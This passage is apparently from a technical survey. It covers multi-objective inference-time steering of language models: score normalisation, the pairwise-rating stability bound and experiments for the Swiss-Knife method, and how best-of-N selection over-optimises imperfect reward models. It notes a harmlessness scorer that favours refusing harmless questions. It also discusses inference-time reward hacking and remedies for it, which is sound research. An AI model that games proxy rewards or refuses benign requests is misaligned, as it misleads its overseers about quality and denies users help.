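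The median standard deviation within a batch was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. At equal weights, these objectives would have about 52%, 39% and 9% of the influence, respectively. If the spreads stayed constant, raw weights of about 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73 would equalise their influence without normalisation.

The next step compares the candidates in pairs. If candidate i has a combined score μ_i and an uncertainty σ_i, its rating is

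R_i = Σ_(j≠i) g( (μ_i − μ_j) / s(σ_i, σ_j) ),

where g is an increasing function with g(−u) = −g(u), and s grows with the uncertainty of either score. Karmakar and colleagues derive this form from six requirements, such as that adding a constant to every score must not change the ranking. Their supplement acknowledges that the proof needs an extra assumption about how uncertainty enters.

In their implementation, g is the probability that a normal random variable is below u, minus one half. This limits how much one inflated score can affect the result. Suppose three candidates score 3, 1 and 0, and s = 1. Sampling in proportion to exp(score) picks the first candidate 84% of the time, rising to almost 100% if its score is raised to 10. Sampling in proportion to exp(rating) picks it 67% of the time before the change and 68% after. If all the uncertainties are equal, however, the ratings rank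 the candidates in the same order as the scores, so pairwise comparison has no effect on a method that always takes the top candidate.

### The stability bound

Suppose errors change every score by at most ε. If the software always takes the highest score, an error of slightly more than half the gap between the top two can change its choice completely. With pairwise ratings and random selection at temperature T, Karmakar and colleagues prove that the total probability that moves between N candidates is at most

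2(N − 1) L ε / (T s_min),

where L is the steepest slope of g and s_min is the value of s for the two smallest uncertainties. With seven candidates, T = 8 and s_min = 1, an error of 0.1 moves at most 6% of the probability.

Random selection alone gives a bound of this kind. A lemma in the paper's proof implies that when selection is in proportion to exp(μ_i/T), with no pairwise comparison, at most ε/T of the probability moves. The advantage of pairwise comparison is therefore that it limits large errors, as in the example with a score of 10.

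The bound also doesn't cover the complete system. It applies to scores after normalisation, and dividing by a small standard deviation can turn a tiny raw error into a large one. An error of 0.001 would exceed the typical spread of the honesty scores. The theorem also leaves out the final selection, which adds the combined score to the tournament rating and normalises both again.

### What the Swiss-Knife experiments support

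Karmakar and colleagues tested seven weight settings on 120 prompts. Qwen2.5-32B judged the responses for quality, safety and honesty, and the harmonic score is the harmonic mean of the three averages.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Frozen 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best of 7 responses | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
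| Parameter averaging | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

The lead of 0.797 over 0.750 is statistically clear, but steering may not be the cause. The 3B model generates all the text in Swiss-Knife, while the strongest baseline is the unsteered 7B model. The paper doesn't include the natural comparison, an unsteered 3B model.

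The selection step also only weakly favours the best candidate. Suppose the seven normalised scores are evenly spaced, the tournament ranks the candidates in the same order as the scores, and the uncertainties are equal. The published settings then pick the best candidate about 23% of the time and the worst about 8%, compared with 14% each for random choice. Accordingly, the weights had little effect. The harmonic score varied by 0.028 across the seven settings, compared with 0.030 for the frozen model, which ignores the weights. With all the weight on honesty, the honesty score was 0.649, lower than the 0.694 reached at two mixed settings.

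The result for MOD is also doubtful. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOD and parameter averaging should both reduce to the helpfulness model and score the same. But in this test, they scored 0.363 and 0.714 for quality, so the MOD baseline probably doesn't implement the product rule correctly.

Switching normalisation off reduced the harmonic score from 0.741 to 0.524 on half the prompts. (These figures are lower than those in the table, apparently because the harmonic mean was taken for each response before averaging.) Honesty fell most and safety hardly changed, as expected from the measured spreads. But the loss was almost as large when a single objective had all the weight (about 0.20) as at mixed settings (0.22), although unequal spreads between objectives can't matter when only one has weight. The test removed every normalisation step, including the one that balances the scores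 against the tournament ratings, so most of the loss probably came from elsewhere in the system rather than from unequal spreads.

Two smaller tests used 125 prompts and only the harmlessness objective. The full method reduced judged toxicity to 0.047, from 0.089 with a tournament that ignored uncertainty and always picked the higher-scoring candidate. Shuffling the uncertainties among the candidates made no clear difference, but replacing the shuffled values with zero lowered the overall score by 0.025. The uncertainty estimates therefore helped by making all the comparisons less decisive, but they didn't identify which candidates the scorers had misjudged. Karmakar and colleagues explain that the estimates measure how confidently a model predicts the next word, not how accurate its reward is.

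Changing the weights or replacing a scorer takes less than a millisecond, but generation is slow. Swiss-Knife produced 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the frozen model, so a 200-token answer would take 94 seconds instead of 8.

### Selecting high scores also selects errors

Even on a common scale, scores contain errors, and selection favours candidates whose scores are too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. If all candidates are equally good and the scoring errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the top score is on average 1.0 too high among 4 candidates and 1.8 too high among 16.

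Worst-case weighting adds a second selection by favoring the objective with the lowest score, so an objective gets weight partly because its scorer underrated it. If two objectives have the same true value and independent errors of this size, the lower score is on average 0.56 too low. With ten objectives, the lowest score is on average 1.54 too low.

A scoring error that is the same for every candidate has no effect under fixed weights, but it can defeat the purpose of maximin. Suppose the scorer for objective 1 rates both A and B one point too low (the "Subtract 1" row in the earlier table). The policy then picks A two thirds of the time, and the true value of objective 2 falls to 0.33, compared with 0.38 under equal weights and 0.50 with no steering.

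If every expected value is wrong by at most ε, the estimated floor is also wrong by at most ε for every policy. The policy that maximises the estimated floor minus the KL penalty is then within 2ε of the best possible, however many objectives there are. This bound holds only if ε covers every policy the method might choose, including those that favour the most overrated responses.

This kind of error may have mattered when Son and colleagues selected complete responses directly by their rewards. The table shows how often the selected response's lower GPT-4o rating beat the lower rating of the reference model's response. It includes the K = 16 results given earlier and adds results for smaller numbers of candidates.

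| Selection rule | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case reward | 53.5% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| Highest equally weighted sum | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness reward only | 52.3% | 52.7% | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 54.9% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 58.5% |

With worst-case selection, the win rate fell from 54.2% at K = 8 to 52.6% at K = 16. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the fall could be chance. The 4.4-point gap between the first two rules at K = 16 is about two standard errors if the rates are independent. Selection on the harmlessness reward alone also got worse, which fits Son and colleagues' explanation that this reward was over-optimised. The scorer favours refusals of harmless questions, and GPT-4o would rate such refusals as unhelpful.

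### How many candidates are too many

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how scoring errors affect best-of-N, the same method as best-of-K. Let ε² be the average squared error of the scores on the reference model's responses. Selecting the best of N makes any response at most N times as likely as before, so the average squared error on the selected response is at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N. Up to constants and a logarithm, the shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most

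C/N + ε√N,

with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. C is larger if the reference model rarely writes the responses that the comparison policy gives. With C = 2 and ε = 0.05, the expression is 0.39 at N = 8, 0.33 at N = 16 and 0.43 at N = 64. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow with √N. In block-wise decoding, the likelihood of a response can rise by a factor of up to K for every block, so the same argument gives almost no protection for long responses.

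InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. A response's probability then rises in proportion to its score above a cutoff, rather than exponentially, so one very high score has less effect. With a fixed penalty strength, the method's performance guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of sampled responses, N, grows. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N became less accurate once N was too large, but InferenceTimePessimism did not.

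Khalaf and colleagues keep the exponential rule but tune its strength. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for this point using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. A more expensive judge can supply the true scores. HedgeTune can tune N, or the temperature of a version that samples from the candidates instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In an artificial test where the scorer misjudged only the top 5% of responses, tuned sampling achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with around 50 or more candidates.

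*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) objects to measuring error by squared differences, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response scores highest. It measures how often the scorer ranks two responses in the wrong order, and judges the result by its win rate. By this standard, best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen. It still gets worse when N is too large, and the paper proposes a regularised version that avoids this problem.

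All three papers study a single reward. With several rewards, ranking each pair of responses correctly is no longer enough. Adding a constant to a reward or halving its scale leaves every ranking unchanged, so the scorers for A and B could rank the blocks perfectly on both objectives and still produce any of the policies in the earlier table. Fixed weights also need the right scales, and maximin needs both the right scales and the right zero points, which training on pairs of responses does not provide.
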